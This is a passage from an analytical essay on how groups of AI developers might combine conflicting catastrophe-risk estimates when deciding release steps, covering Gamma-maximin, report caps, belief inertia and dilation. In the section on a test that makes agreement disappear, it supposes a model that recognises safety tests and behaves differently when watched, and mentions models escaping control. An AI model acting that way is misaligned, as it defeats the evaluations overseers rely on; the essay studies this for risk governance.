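Each expert may also have a credal set and value each option by its lowest expected value in that set. The group gets the same answer whether it combines these valuations or the full sets, so a company wouldn't have to disclose its whole range of probabilities. But this applies caution twice, once when E reports its own worst case and again when the group picks the weights that give the option its lowest value.

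The main theorem derives the rule from an axiom called Expert Uncertainty Aversion. Under this axiom, if every expert values an option at least as highly as some weighted average of her valuations of other options, the group must do the same with its own valuations. *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions* (Hill 2012) shows that it is enough to assume a simpler principle, that the group must prefer whatever all the experts prefer. This holds if the rule has to work for every possible combination of expert views and the group's valuation of an option depends only on the experts' valuations of it.

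Bommier, Fabre and colleagues (2022) warn in *Disagreement Aversion* that unanimity can be spurious when people agree for conflicting reasons. Suppose one developer thinks a model has a 1% chance of being powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and a 50% chance of escaping control if it is. Another puts these figures at 80% and 1%. Their catastrophe estimates are 0.5% and 0.8%, so both favour release. But if the first developer is right about control and the second about power, the risk is 40%. The deferral rule would also miss this danger, because it uses only each developer's final estimate.

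With just two developers, using weights between 1 − α and α for each gives the same scores as the Hurwicz rule, as long as α is at least one half. Crès and colleagues note that Gajdos and Vergnaud (2012), in *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information*, independently arrived at this symmetrical version. In the earlier dispute between A and B over staging, the group would hold back if each developer's weight ranged from 40% to 60%, but would choose the staged release if it ranged from 35% to 65%. Partial weight can therefore support a compromise without giving full weight to either developer's most pessimistic estimate.

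### How an alarmist can still block

All of these verdicts assume that E reports 20%. Under a plain average of the five estimates, E has a weight of one fifth and can block the step by reporting anything above 11.4%, which E's honest estimate already exceeds.

To see how this works in general, suppose one estimator has weight w and reports r, the others' estimates average m, and m is below the risk threshold t. The group holds back when

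wr + (1 − w)m > t, or equivalently r > (t − (1 − w)m)/w.

Since nobody can report more than 100%, the estimator is able to block the step whenever

w > (t − m)/(1 − m).

The other four developers' estimates average 0.9%, so any weight above about 2.1% gives E a veto. A group using a plain average would need at least 48 members to be safe from one such report. As a rule of thumb, an estimator can always block a step if their weight is greater than the risk threshold, even when everyone else puts the risk at zero.

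This makes small weights more dangerous than they look. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) describes a decision-maker who gives two less credible experts a total weight of 20%. She can safely listen to the more optimistic of them, because a mistake by that expert can't distort her belief too much. This reasoning works for optimists, since someone with a weight of 20% who reports zero can lower the group's figure by at most a fifth, for example from 5% to 4%. But someone with the same weight who reports 100% can raise the figure from 1% to 20.8%.

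A graver possible catastrophe lowers the threshold, which makes the problem worse. The table assumes that the others' average is always three-tenths of the threshold, as in the example.

| Risk threshold | Report that blocks under a plain average of five | Weight that gives a veto |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 11.4% | 2.1% |
| 0.3% | 1.14% | 0.21% |
| 0.001% | 0.0038% | 0.0007% |

The other rules have the same weakness, except the contamination model that already allows for any distribution. The next table gives the weight at which the group starts to hold back if E reports 20% and if E reports 100%.

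| Rule | What the weight applies to | E reports 20% | E reports 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurwicz | The worst expected value | 14.6% | 2.9% |
| Median contaminated by the developers' views | The contamination | 10.5% | 2.0% |
| Median contaminated by any distribution | The contamination | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Set of weights, rest shared equally | E's highest weight | 11.0% | 2.1% |
| Smooth ambiguity, a = 0.08 | E's weight | 5.0% | 0.007% |

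The smooth model is by far the easiest to capture, because aversion to ambiguity magnifies the largest expected loss. At that level of aversion, a developer could stop the step even if the group thought the developer had only a one in 10,000 chance of being right.

### Caps on reports

A group can limit this power by capping reports, counting any estimate above the cap as equal to the cap. If the group uses a plain average and the other developers keep their present estimates, the cap has to be 11.4% or lower to stop one developer from blocking the step.

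Unlike trimming, a cap leaves the pessimist some influence. If the cap is 10%, E's 20% counts as 10%, the average is 2.72%, and the group goes ahead. The group would hold back if D's estimate rose above 3.4%. If it had dropped E's estimate and averaged the rest, D's would have had to rise above 10.4%. A cap also gives an honest outlier no reason to lower its estimate to avoid exclusion, which E would have if the group dropped every estimate more than ten times the median.

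But any cap low enough to take the veto away from an alarmist or a liar also takes it away from an E that is honest and right. E can then block a decision only if somebody else is at least a little worried. That requirement is reasonable if E can share its evidence and dangerous if it can't.

A fixed cap also stops working when the stakes rise. At a threshold of 0.3%, the cap would have to be 1.14%, so the group would treat a sincere warning of a one in five chance of extinction as a warning of about one in 90. Setting the cap at a multiple of the median avoids choosing a new figure for each step, but it shrinks E's warning just as much when the other estimates are low.

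Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities makes moderate exaggeration less effective. With equal weights, E would have to report about 96.5% to block the step. However, a report of exactly 100% has infinite log-odds and blocks every step, however small E's weight. Capping reports at 95% would prevent that and would distort few sincere reports, since few honest developers would go that high. But with log-odds averaging, an honest estimate of 50% or even 90% couldn't stop the step either, unless other developers were more worried too.

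### Fanaticism and disputed values

This problem resembles the fanaticism that trimming can limit when a machine has to act on several moral theories. Maximising expected choiceworthiness, a popular way to combine the theories, multiplies each theory's evaluation of an action by the credence in that theory and adds up the results. Szabo and colleagues illustrate its fanaticism with a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. The robot can see one collapsed person in the right-hand room. Four residents live in the left-hand room, and there is a 50% chance that they are at home. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory, which favours the left-hand room because the expected number of lives saved is higher, and 1% credence in a theory on which leaving the visible person to die is a far more serious wrong.

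| | Utilitarian theory, 99% | Duty-based theory, 1% | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-hand room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right-hand room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right because of a theory to which it gives very little credence. Szabo and colleagues prove that this method is fanatical however small that credence is.

A weighted average of catastrophe estimates isn't quite that bad, because probabilities can't exceed 100%. If E's weight is below 2.1%, E can't block the step, whatever probability it reports. But this protection depends on the developers agreeing about how bad a catastrophe would be. If E could also choose that value, then with a weight of 1% and an honest estimate of 20%, it could block the step by valuing catastrophe below about −1,050 instead of −97. A group that gives its members partial weights should therefore agree on the values of the outcomes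 together and let individual members report only probabilities.

### Conflicting estimates of global warming

The economists Millner, Dietz and Heal (2012) applied the smooth model to a real scientific dispute in *Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy*. They used 20 published probability distributions for climate sensitivity, which is how much the Earth eventually warms if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. Malte Meinshausen and colleagues had collated these for a 2009 study. The distributions disagreed, particularly about the chance of extreme warming. Nobody could pick the best one by testing them against the historical record, because the scientists had already used that record to produce them.

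Millner and colleagues gave each distribution a weight of 1/20 and ran the results through DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate. They compared business as usual with a policy that limits carbon dioxide to twice its pre-industrial level. For each, they found the constant level of consumption that would give people the same welfare, and they measured the policy's benefit as the percentage increase in that level. They used two assumptions about damage. In both, warming of 2.5°C costs 1.7% of GDP, but warming of 5°C costs 6.5% in one and 25% in the other.

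With the steeper damages and a discount rate of 0.1% a year, the policy's benefit was about 20% without ambiguity aversion and about 45% with an aversion coefficient of 10. That coefficient was the top of the range that Millner and colleagues considered plausible. With the flatter damages, ambiguity aversion hardly mattered. The disagreement about warming was the same in both cases, so the difference came from how much harm the worst distributions implied. As aversion increased further, the worst distribution came to dominate the evaluation, much as E does under Gamma-maximin.

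The policy was better than business as usual even without ambiguity aversion, so aversion only strengthened the case for it. For the five developers, aversion reverses the decision. The study also compared two fixed policies and didn't look for the best one. It assumed either that scientists would settle the dispute after one 30-year period or that they never would.

Its general result is more useful to developers. Ambiguity aversion favours options whose expected values vary less from one model to another. Cutting emissions reduces this variation, since most of the disagreement is about what happens if the planet gets hot. Holding back also reduces it if everyone agrees that waiting is safe. But B thinks waiting is dangerous, and A and B nearly agree on the expected value of the staged release. If they have equal weights in their dispute over staging, holding back therefore ranks highest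 under the smooth model at low levels of aversion, and the staged release ranks highest at higher levels.

The climate scientists' distributions came from data and physical models, whereas the developers' estimates are mostly judgement. The scientists also published their distributions before anyone proposed using them in this calculation, so they had no reason to exaggerate to influence its result. A developer that knows its weight and the group's aversion can work out exactly what to report to get the result it wants.

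### Whether the weights are arbitrary

The obvious objection is that partial-weight rules bring back the problem Gamma-maximin was supposed to avoid. If we have no reason to give E any particular weight, we also have no reason to choose an α of 14% over 15%. The smooth model requires five weights and an aversion parameter.

Even equal weights involve choices. Millner, Dietz and Heal's *Ambiguity and climate policy*, an earlier version of the climate study, lists the sources of the 20 distributions, which come from only 16 studies. Four of those studies supplied two distributions each, based on different starting assumptions, so weighting the distributions equally gave these four studies twice the weight of the others. The published version calls the weights subjective, but says that some weighting is probably unavoidable for anyone who wants to use all the information.

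Defenders of partial weight can reply that the deferral rule in effect gives E a weight of one, which is also a choice. That rule is the Hurwicz rule with α = 1, or the developers' contamination model with ε = 1, and the smooth model approaches it as ambiguity aversion increases without limit. A group that says it can't justify 15% has no better justification for 100%. This reply is convincing, but it doesn't help the group choose between 10% and 15%.

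A practical advantage of the deferral rule is that its weight of one is easy to remember and nobody can quietly adjust it before an important decision. If companies could reset α for each step, they could get whatever verdict they wanted. Negotiating a weight may also do harm. In *Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement*, Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo (2023) find that bargaining experts act on a compromise belief that gives more weight to the pessimists, but that bargaining can leave every expert worse off whatever turns out to be true.

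However, the group often doesn't need a precise weight. If E's report is 20%, a weight below 10% means going ahead and one above 15% means holding back under the Hurwicz rule, the set of weights and the median contaminated by the developers' views. *Ambiguous Aggregation of Expert Opinions* (Athanassoglou, Bosetti and de Maere d'Aertrycke, 2012) takes a related approach to funding research when experts disagree about a technology, treating the right way to combine their opinions as uncertain. The five developers could do the same and argue only when the range of weights they consider reasonable includes the point where the verdict changes.

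The developers would probably find it easier to agree on verdicts than on weights. Before anyone reports an estimate, they could ask how high a lone estimate would have to be to stop a step if the other four averaged 0.9%. If they settled on 40%, the lone developer's weight would be about 5.4%. They would also know that a rival who wanted to stop the step would only have to report 41%.

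## How the decision changes with new evidence

Developers keep testing their models between decisions, and the deferral rule is more acceptable if good results can remove an objection. They usually can, but if the credal set is wide enough, no amount of evidence will narrow it. In some cases, a group that follows Gamma-maximin would pay to avoid a free safety test.

### What would lift E's objection

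The standard way to update a credal set is to update each probability function in it separately, by Bayes' rule. The arithmetic is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If evidence is ten times more likely when a step is safe than when it would cause a catastrophe, each developer divides their odds of catastrophe by ten.

E's estimate of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, and the 3% risk threshold to odds of about 0.031. To bring E down to the threshold, evidence has to be about 8 times as likely if the step is safe as if it is unsafe. The same evidence would lower D's estimate from 2% to 0.25% and A's from 0.1% to 0.012%, but under the deferral rule only the change in E's estimate matters.

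Suppose the developers run small, independent trial releases. Each trial has a 0.1% chance of a minor incident if the full step is safe, and either a 20% or a 1% chance if it is dangerous. The table shows how many incident-free trials would bring the highest estimate in the credal set below 3%.

| Highest estimate | How many times likelier the evidence must be if the step is safe | Clean trials needed, 20% incident chance | Clean trials needed, 1% incident chance |
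|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7 | 3 | 59 |
| 20% | 8.1 | 10 | 231 |
| 50% | 32 | 16 | 385 |
| 90% | 291 | 26 | 627 |
| 99% | 3,201 | 37 | 892 |
| 100% | No evidence is enough | Never | Never |

Someone at 99% needs evidence about 400 times stronger than E does, but fewer than four times as many clean trials, because each one divides the odds again. What the trials can reveal matters more than how worried the pessimist is. If E expects a danger only at full scale, clean smaller-scale trials aren't evidence against it.

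Bad news can change the developers' estimates much faster. With the 20% incident chance, a single incident is 200 times as likely if the step is dangerous as if it is safe, so it would raise even A's probability of danger from 0.1% to about 17%.

Evidence can lower a developer's estimate of 99% but not an estimate of 100%, because dividing infinite odds by any number leaves them infinite. A group that wants its decisions to respond to evidence should therefore reject estimates of exactly 100%.

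### Belief inertia

A credal set can have the same problem even if no single member is certain. Suppose the set contains every probability strictly between 0 and 100%. Evidence that lowers a probability of 20% to 3% also lowers 67% to 20%, and 99.88% to about 99%. Every member has moved, but the range still runs from 0 to 100%. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

The usual example is a coin of unknown bias. If your credal set starts with every possible view of the coin and you then see 500 heads and 500 tails in a thousand flips, your probability for heads on the next flip still ranges from 0 to 100%, even though the flips look like excellent evidence that the coin is nearly fair. This is because, for any figure in that range, some member of the set still assigns it after the flips. James Joyce, who wanted credal sets to include whatever the evidence doesn't exclude, accepts this result.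 He thinks that if you know nothing about the coin, you also know nothing about how the flips should change your mind.

Joyce also mentioned a possible repair, though he didn't endorse it: excluding members that start out too close to 0 or 100% or that rule out some range of biases from the start. Vallinder proves in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that this isn't enough. The range starts out narrower than 0 to 100%, but evidence never narrows it further. Suppose all members initially expect between 0.1% and 20% of trial releases to go wrong. One of them may start at 19.95% and be as confident as if it had already watched 20,000 trials. After 1,000 clean trials, it still expects 19% to go wrong. Limiting members' initial confidence would work better. If no member could start with more confidence than 100 earlier trials would justify, the highest figure after 1,000 clean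 trials would be 1.8%.

Vallinder argues that Joyce's approach spreads inertia beyond strange coins, where it might be tolerable, to nearly everything. Before any evidence arrives, the approach rules out almost no probability for any claim that could be true or false. Learning the objective chance of an event would narrow the range, but you would first need some idea of which physical theory gives the right chance, and your range for each theory is just as wide. You could defer to an expert, but your probability that this person is an expert also runs from 0 to 100%. So you keep the full range for every claim that your evidence doesn't logically prove or disprove.

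This would mean that developers who held back at first would hold back forever. No test can logically prove that an untried step is safe, and a report by outside evaluators wouldn't help a group that had no view about whether to trust them.

There are several replies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the statistician Peter Walley regarded a range of 0 to 100% as a trivial model of complete ignorance, and noted that a slightly narrower set can lead to reasonable conclusions. The philosopher Susanna Rinard argues that the full range is never a legitimate state of belief. Another option is to discard members that gave the evidence too low a probability, much as Epstein and Schneider's test does. Vallinder objects that the result can then depend on the order in which evidence arrives, and that the group may end up with no members. He is more hopeful about weighting the members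 or ranking judgements by confidence, so that the group can learn even if the range stays the same. That wouldn't help under Gamma-maximin, which doesn't use the weights.

Vallinder concludes that anyone who wants to learn must either add structure of this kind or accept that the initial set is largely a matter of choice. The five developers can easily accept the second option, because their set only ever contained the views of credible developers. With five definite estimates, ten informative trials can be enough to settle the decision. Inertia is a strong reason not to add a hypothetical estimate of 99.99% that nobody believes.

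### A test that makes agreement disappear

So far the developers have agreed about which results are reassuring. Now suppose two other developers, F and G, both put the risk of a step at 2%. They are about to run a safety test that both think the model is equally likely to pass or fail. F would take a pass as good news. G would take it as bad news, because G suspects that the model behaves differently when it is being tested. G therefore thinks a dangerous model would probably pass, while a model that fails is at least not hiding anything.

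| | Before the test | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| F's estimate | 2% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| G's estimate | 2% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Lowest expected value of going ahead | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gamma-maximin | Go ahead | Hold back | Hold back |

Both developers are consistent, since the average of 0.5% and 3.5% is 2%. On G's view, a model that would cause a catastrophe passes 87.5% of the time, and a safe one about 49%. This is plausible, because researchers have found that advanced models can sometimes recognise a test and that some behave differently when they do.

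The range of estimates widens from a single figure to 0.5–3.5% whatever the result, an effect called dilation. Dilation doesn't always change the decision. If the two readings were 1.5% and 2.5%, the range would still widen, but the group would go ahead after either result.

The group can predict that if it runs the test, it will hold back and get 0. If it skips the test, it will go ahead, which both developers value at +1. So it would give up any amount less than 1, a third of the value of a successful step, to avoid a free test. In practice, it might release the model on Monday, before test results due on Tuesday can make it hold back.

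### Good's theorem

This is disturbing because someone with a single probability function never has a reason to avoid free evidence, as the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. If F alone were in charge, F would go ahead after a pass, for +2.5, and hold back after a fail, for 0. The average is +1.25, better than the +1 from going ahead without the test. G would also average +1.25, by going ahead after a fail and holding back after a pass.

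The general proof is short. Let f(j, k) be the probability of result k multiplied by the expected value of option j after that result. Someone who decides before seeing the result has to pick one option for all results, while someone who waits can pick the best option for each. And

Σ_k max_j f(j, k) ≥ max_j Σ_k f(j, k),

because the best option for a particular result is at least as good, given that result, as the option that is best on average. The theorem assumes that the person updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected value, and that the evidence really is free. A test that delays a release by a month or reveals a model's abilities to a rival isn't free.

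F and G each satisfy these conditions, so each would want the test if they could decide what to do afterwards. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) explains why they may still agree to avoid it, since neither will control that decision. F knows that G will object after a pass, and G knows that F will object after a fail. Similarly, Odysseus would rather sail past the sirens untied, but he has himself tied to the mast because he knows he would otherwise go to them.

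In Bradley and Steele's example, two urns hold ten marbles each, and ten of the twenty marbles are black. A coin toss selects an urn, and you can bet on a marble drawn from it, winning 3 if it is black and losing 1 if it is white. If you don't know which urn was selected, your probability of black is 50% and the bet's expected value is +1. If you learn which urn it was, your probability of black ranges from 0 to 100%, even though the urn's name gives you no information about its contents. The bet's lowest expected value is then −1, so you reject it under Gamma-maximin. You would therefore pay almost 1 to avoid learning which urn was selected.

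A group is averse to free evidence only when it would otherwise go ahead. Suppose E already blocks a step, and holding back has a fixed value of 0. After a test, the group will go ahead only if every developer then expects a gain, so every developer expects testing to be worth at least 0 overall. The group therefore has no reason to avoid the test. The aversion is more worrying because it affects steps that the deferral rule would allow, and a test might have prevented one of them.

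### Seidenfeld's criticism and more permissive rules

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld traced the problem to Gamma-maximin's violation of the independence axiom. Suppose you prefer A to B, but you prefer a lottery between B and C to one between A and C with the same probabilities. If you wait to choose until you know whether you are getting C, you will choose A whenever you aren't, so waiting in effect gives you the lottery between A and C. You prefer the lottery between B and C, which you can get by choosing B in advance, so you would pay to choose before you know. Economists call this behaviour dynamically inconsistent, because you would later reject the choice you now want to make.

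Going ahead before the test is attractive to F and G for the same reason that mixtures are attractive in Ellsberg's urns. Each developer's fear about one test result is balanced by reassurance from the other result, but only until the test shows which result holds.

Bradley and Steele would rather accept a rule that leaves some pairs of options unranked, as maximality does, than violate independence. After the test, maximality permits both going ahead and holding back, because F and G disagree, so the group can't predict which it will do. By F's estimates, testing could be worth as much as +1.25 or as little as −0.25, depending on what the group does afterward. Paying a small fee to skip the test is worth slightly less than +1, so neither testing nor skipping is clearly better, and maximality permits both.

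Bradley and Steele prove that maximality never requires anyone to avoid free evidence. Whatever the result of a test, the option that a given member then thinks best is permissible. So if the group tests, it may do exactly what this member would have done, which by Good's theorem the member expects to be at least as good as not testing. They conclude that rationality should forbid only rules that require avoiding free evidence, and that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities can do better.

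This is an advantage over Gamma-maximin, but a limited one for developers who need a single answer. After the test, maximality permits F and G to do either. If they use Gamma-maximin to break the tie, they know they will hold back, so both prefer to skip the test. Combining the two rules, as suggested earlier, therefore brings the problem back.

### Deciding what to do before the test

A group can keep Gamma-maximin and avoid the problem if it chooses a plan before the test and follows it afterwards. F and G have four plans.

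| Plan | Expected value to F | Expected value to G | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead whatever the result | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Go ahead only after a pass | +1.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Go ahead only after a fail | −0.25 | +1.25 | −0.25 |
| Hold back whatever the result | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under Gamma-maximin, the best plan is to go ahead whatever the test result, and the group no longer gains anything by skipping the test. Ye shows in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* that this holds generally, because more informative evidence always makes more plans available, and extra options can't make you worse off by your present standards if you are certain to follow the plan you now think best. Ye's result covers most rules for uncertainty, but not those under which adding an option can make a previously rejected one acceptable. Minimax regret is one of these, as the earlier staging example showed.

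Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to follow such a plan once you would rather do something else. Ye takes no side, and claims only that evidence is valuable to people who will follow the plan. Companies could commit themselves by signing a contract more easily than a person can by making a resolution. But F would then have to accept a release after a failed safety test, at a risk F considers too high. The plan therefore suspends the deferral rule exactly when a developer wants to use it. It also covers only the results the group anticipated. It would be reckless to go ahead with a release because of an earlier promise if the test revealed a kind of failure nobody had imagined.

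### Rectangular sets of priors

In 2003, Epstein and Schneider instead proposed enlarging the credal set until the decisions before and after the test agree. The enlarged set is rectangular, which means it includes every combination of the members' views about the risk after each result. For F and G, this adds someone who would put the risk at 3.5% after either result, and who therefore also puts it at 3.5% before the test. It also adds someone who would put it at 0.5% after either result. The range before the test is then 0.5–3.5%, so the group holds back from the start.

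This removes the inconsistency and any reason to avoid the test, but it has a serious drawback. F and G both think the step is worth taking, yet they hold back because of a third view that neither finds credible. The set also depends on the testing schedule. The group would have gone ahead before anybody planned the test, so a developer who wanted to stop the step could propose a test that the others were sure to interpret differently.

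The philosopher Roger White argues for accepting the wider range because, if you already know what your range will be whatever you learn, you should adopt it now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the beliefs after the two results differ, even though the ranges match. F is the optimist after a pass, and G is the optimist after a fail. Each already satisfies White's principle individually, since their present estimate is the average of the estimates they expect to have later.

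### Whether dilation is a fault

It may be better to accept dilation as the natural result of an honest disagreement. F and G both responded reasonably to the test, and it would be false to report that they still agreed. Eva and Stern's *Comparative Opinion Loss* shows that evidence can also leave people with fewer definite opinions under a much broader range of theories, so dilation isn't just an artefact of credal sets.

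On this view, the verdict before the test is the suspicious one. F and G both said 2%, but for conflicting reasons, so their agreement is an example of the spurious unanimity that Bommier and colleagues warn about. They already disagreed about whether the model hides its behaviour, and the test exposed that disagreement.

This justifies dilation, but not paying to avoid the test. The group would do better to spend the money on finding out whose interpretation is right. If researchers could show that the model can't tell tests from ordinary use, G would presumably read the results as F does. A pass would then leave both at 0.5%, and the group would go ahead. If researchers showed that the model can tell the difference, F and G would both know to look for a different test.

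### Asking the objector what would change her mind

A group could require anyone who objects to a step to state in advance what evidence would change her estimate, and by how much. E might say that ten clean trials would bring her estimate below 3%. The others would then know how much testing it would take to meet her objection and could decide whether to run the trials. If they do, E can't then demand fifty without explaining what she has learned since.

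The requirement also exposes some bad objections. A person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates she expects to have after the test, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is. An objector is therefore inconsistent if a fail would raise her estimate of the risk but a pass would not lower it. If no evidence could change her estimate, she is treating it as a certainty.

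The statements would show, early enough to choose a different test, that F and G would interpret the test's results in opposite ways. This seems to be the procedure's main benefit, because it helps even when everyone is honest.

Asking an objector to say in advance what evidence would change her mind works much less well against a rival who wants a delay. The rival can ask for 892 trials, or for a test that nobody yet knows how to run. The group could insist on a feasible test, but that would silence a sincere developer who thinks the danger will appear only at full scale. Publishing the test in advance lets the company that built the model train it to pass, which would make a pass less informative. Evidence can also arrive that the objector didn't foresee, so she should have to explain any departure from her statement but not be bound to a number.

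### Letting objections expire

The other procedural answer is to let an objection lapse after a fixed period, say six months, unless the objector renews it with reasons. That would keep an objection based on an old model's behaviour from blocking a new model forever just because nobody had withdrawn it. A rival using an objection to stall would have to give its reasons every six months, and evaluators could compare them.

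But time alone isn't evidence. If nobody has learned anything in six months, E's estimate should still be 20%. A group that goes ahead because the objection has expired takes a step that E still expects to be worth −17. This is a form of trimming in which the group drops an estimate because time has passed.

The passage of time is evidence only if the objector expected to see something by now. Suppose E thinks that, if the step is dangerous, similar models already in use have a 10% chance each month of showing a clear warning sign, and that otherwise they will show none. Six months without a sign lower E's estimate from 20% to about 12%, and it takes 20 such months to bring it below 3%. By E's own reasoning, a six-month limit would therefore end the objection 14 months too early.

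Expiry could also let A to D get their way by waiting. If E has asked for ten trials and they refuse to run them, the lack of trials has to count as a sufficient reason to renew. If a step can't be undone, a missed deadline should lead to a review in which someone asks E for her current estimate, not to automatic permission.

The evidence the objector asked for is a better trigger than a calendar date. Once all ten trials have found no problem, E's objection would lapse unless she gave a new reason. If no feasible test exists, the group still has to decide how long to defer to an estimate it can't check.
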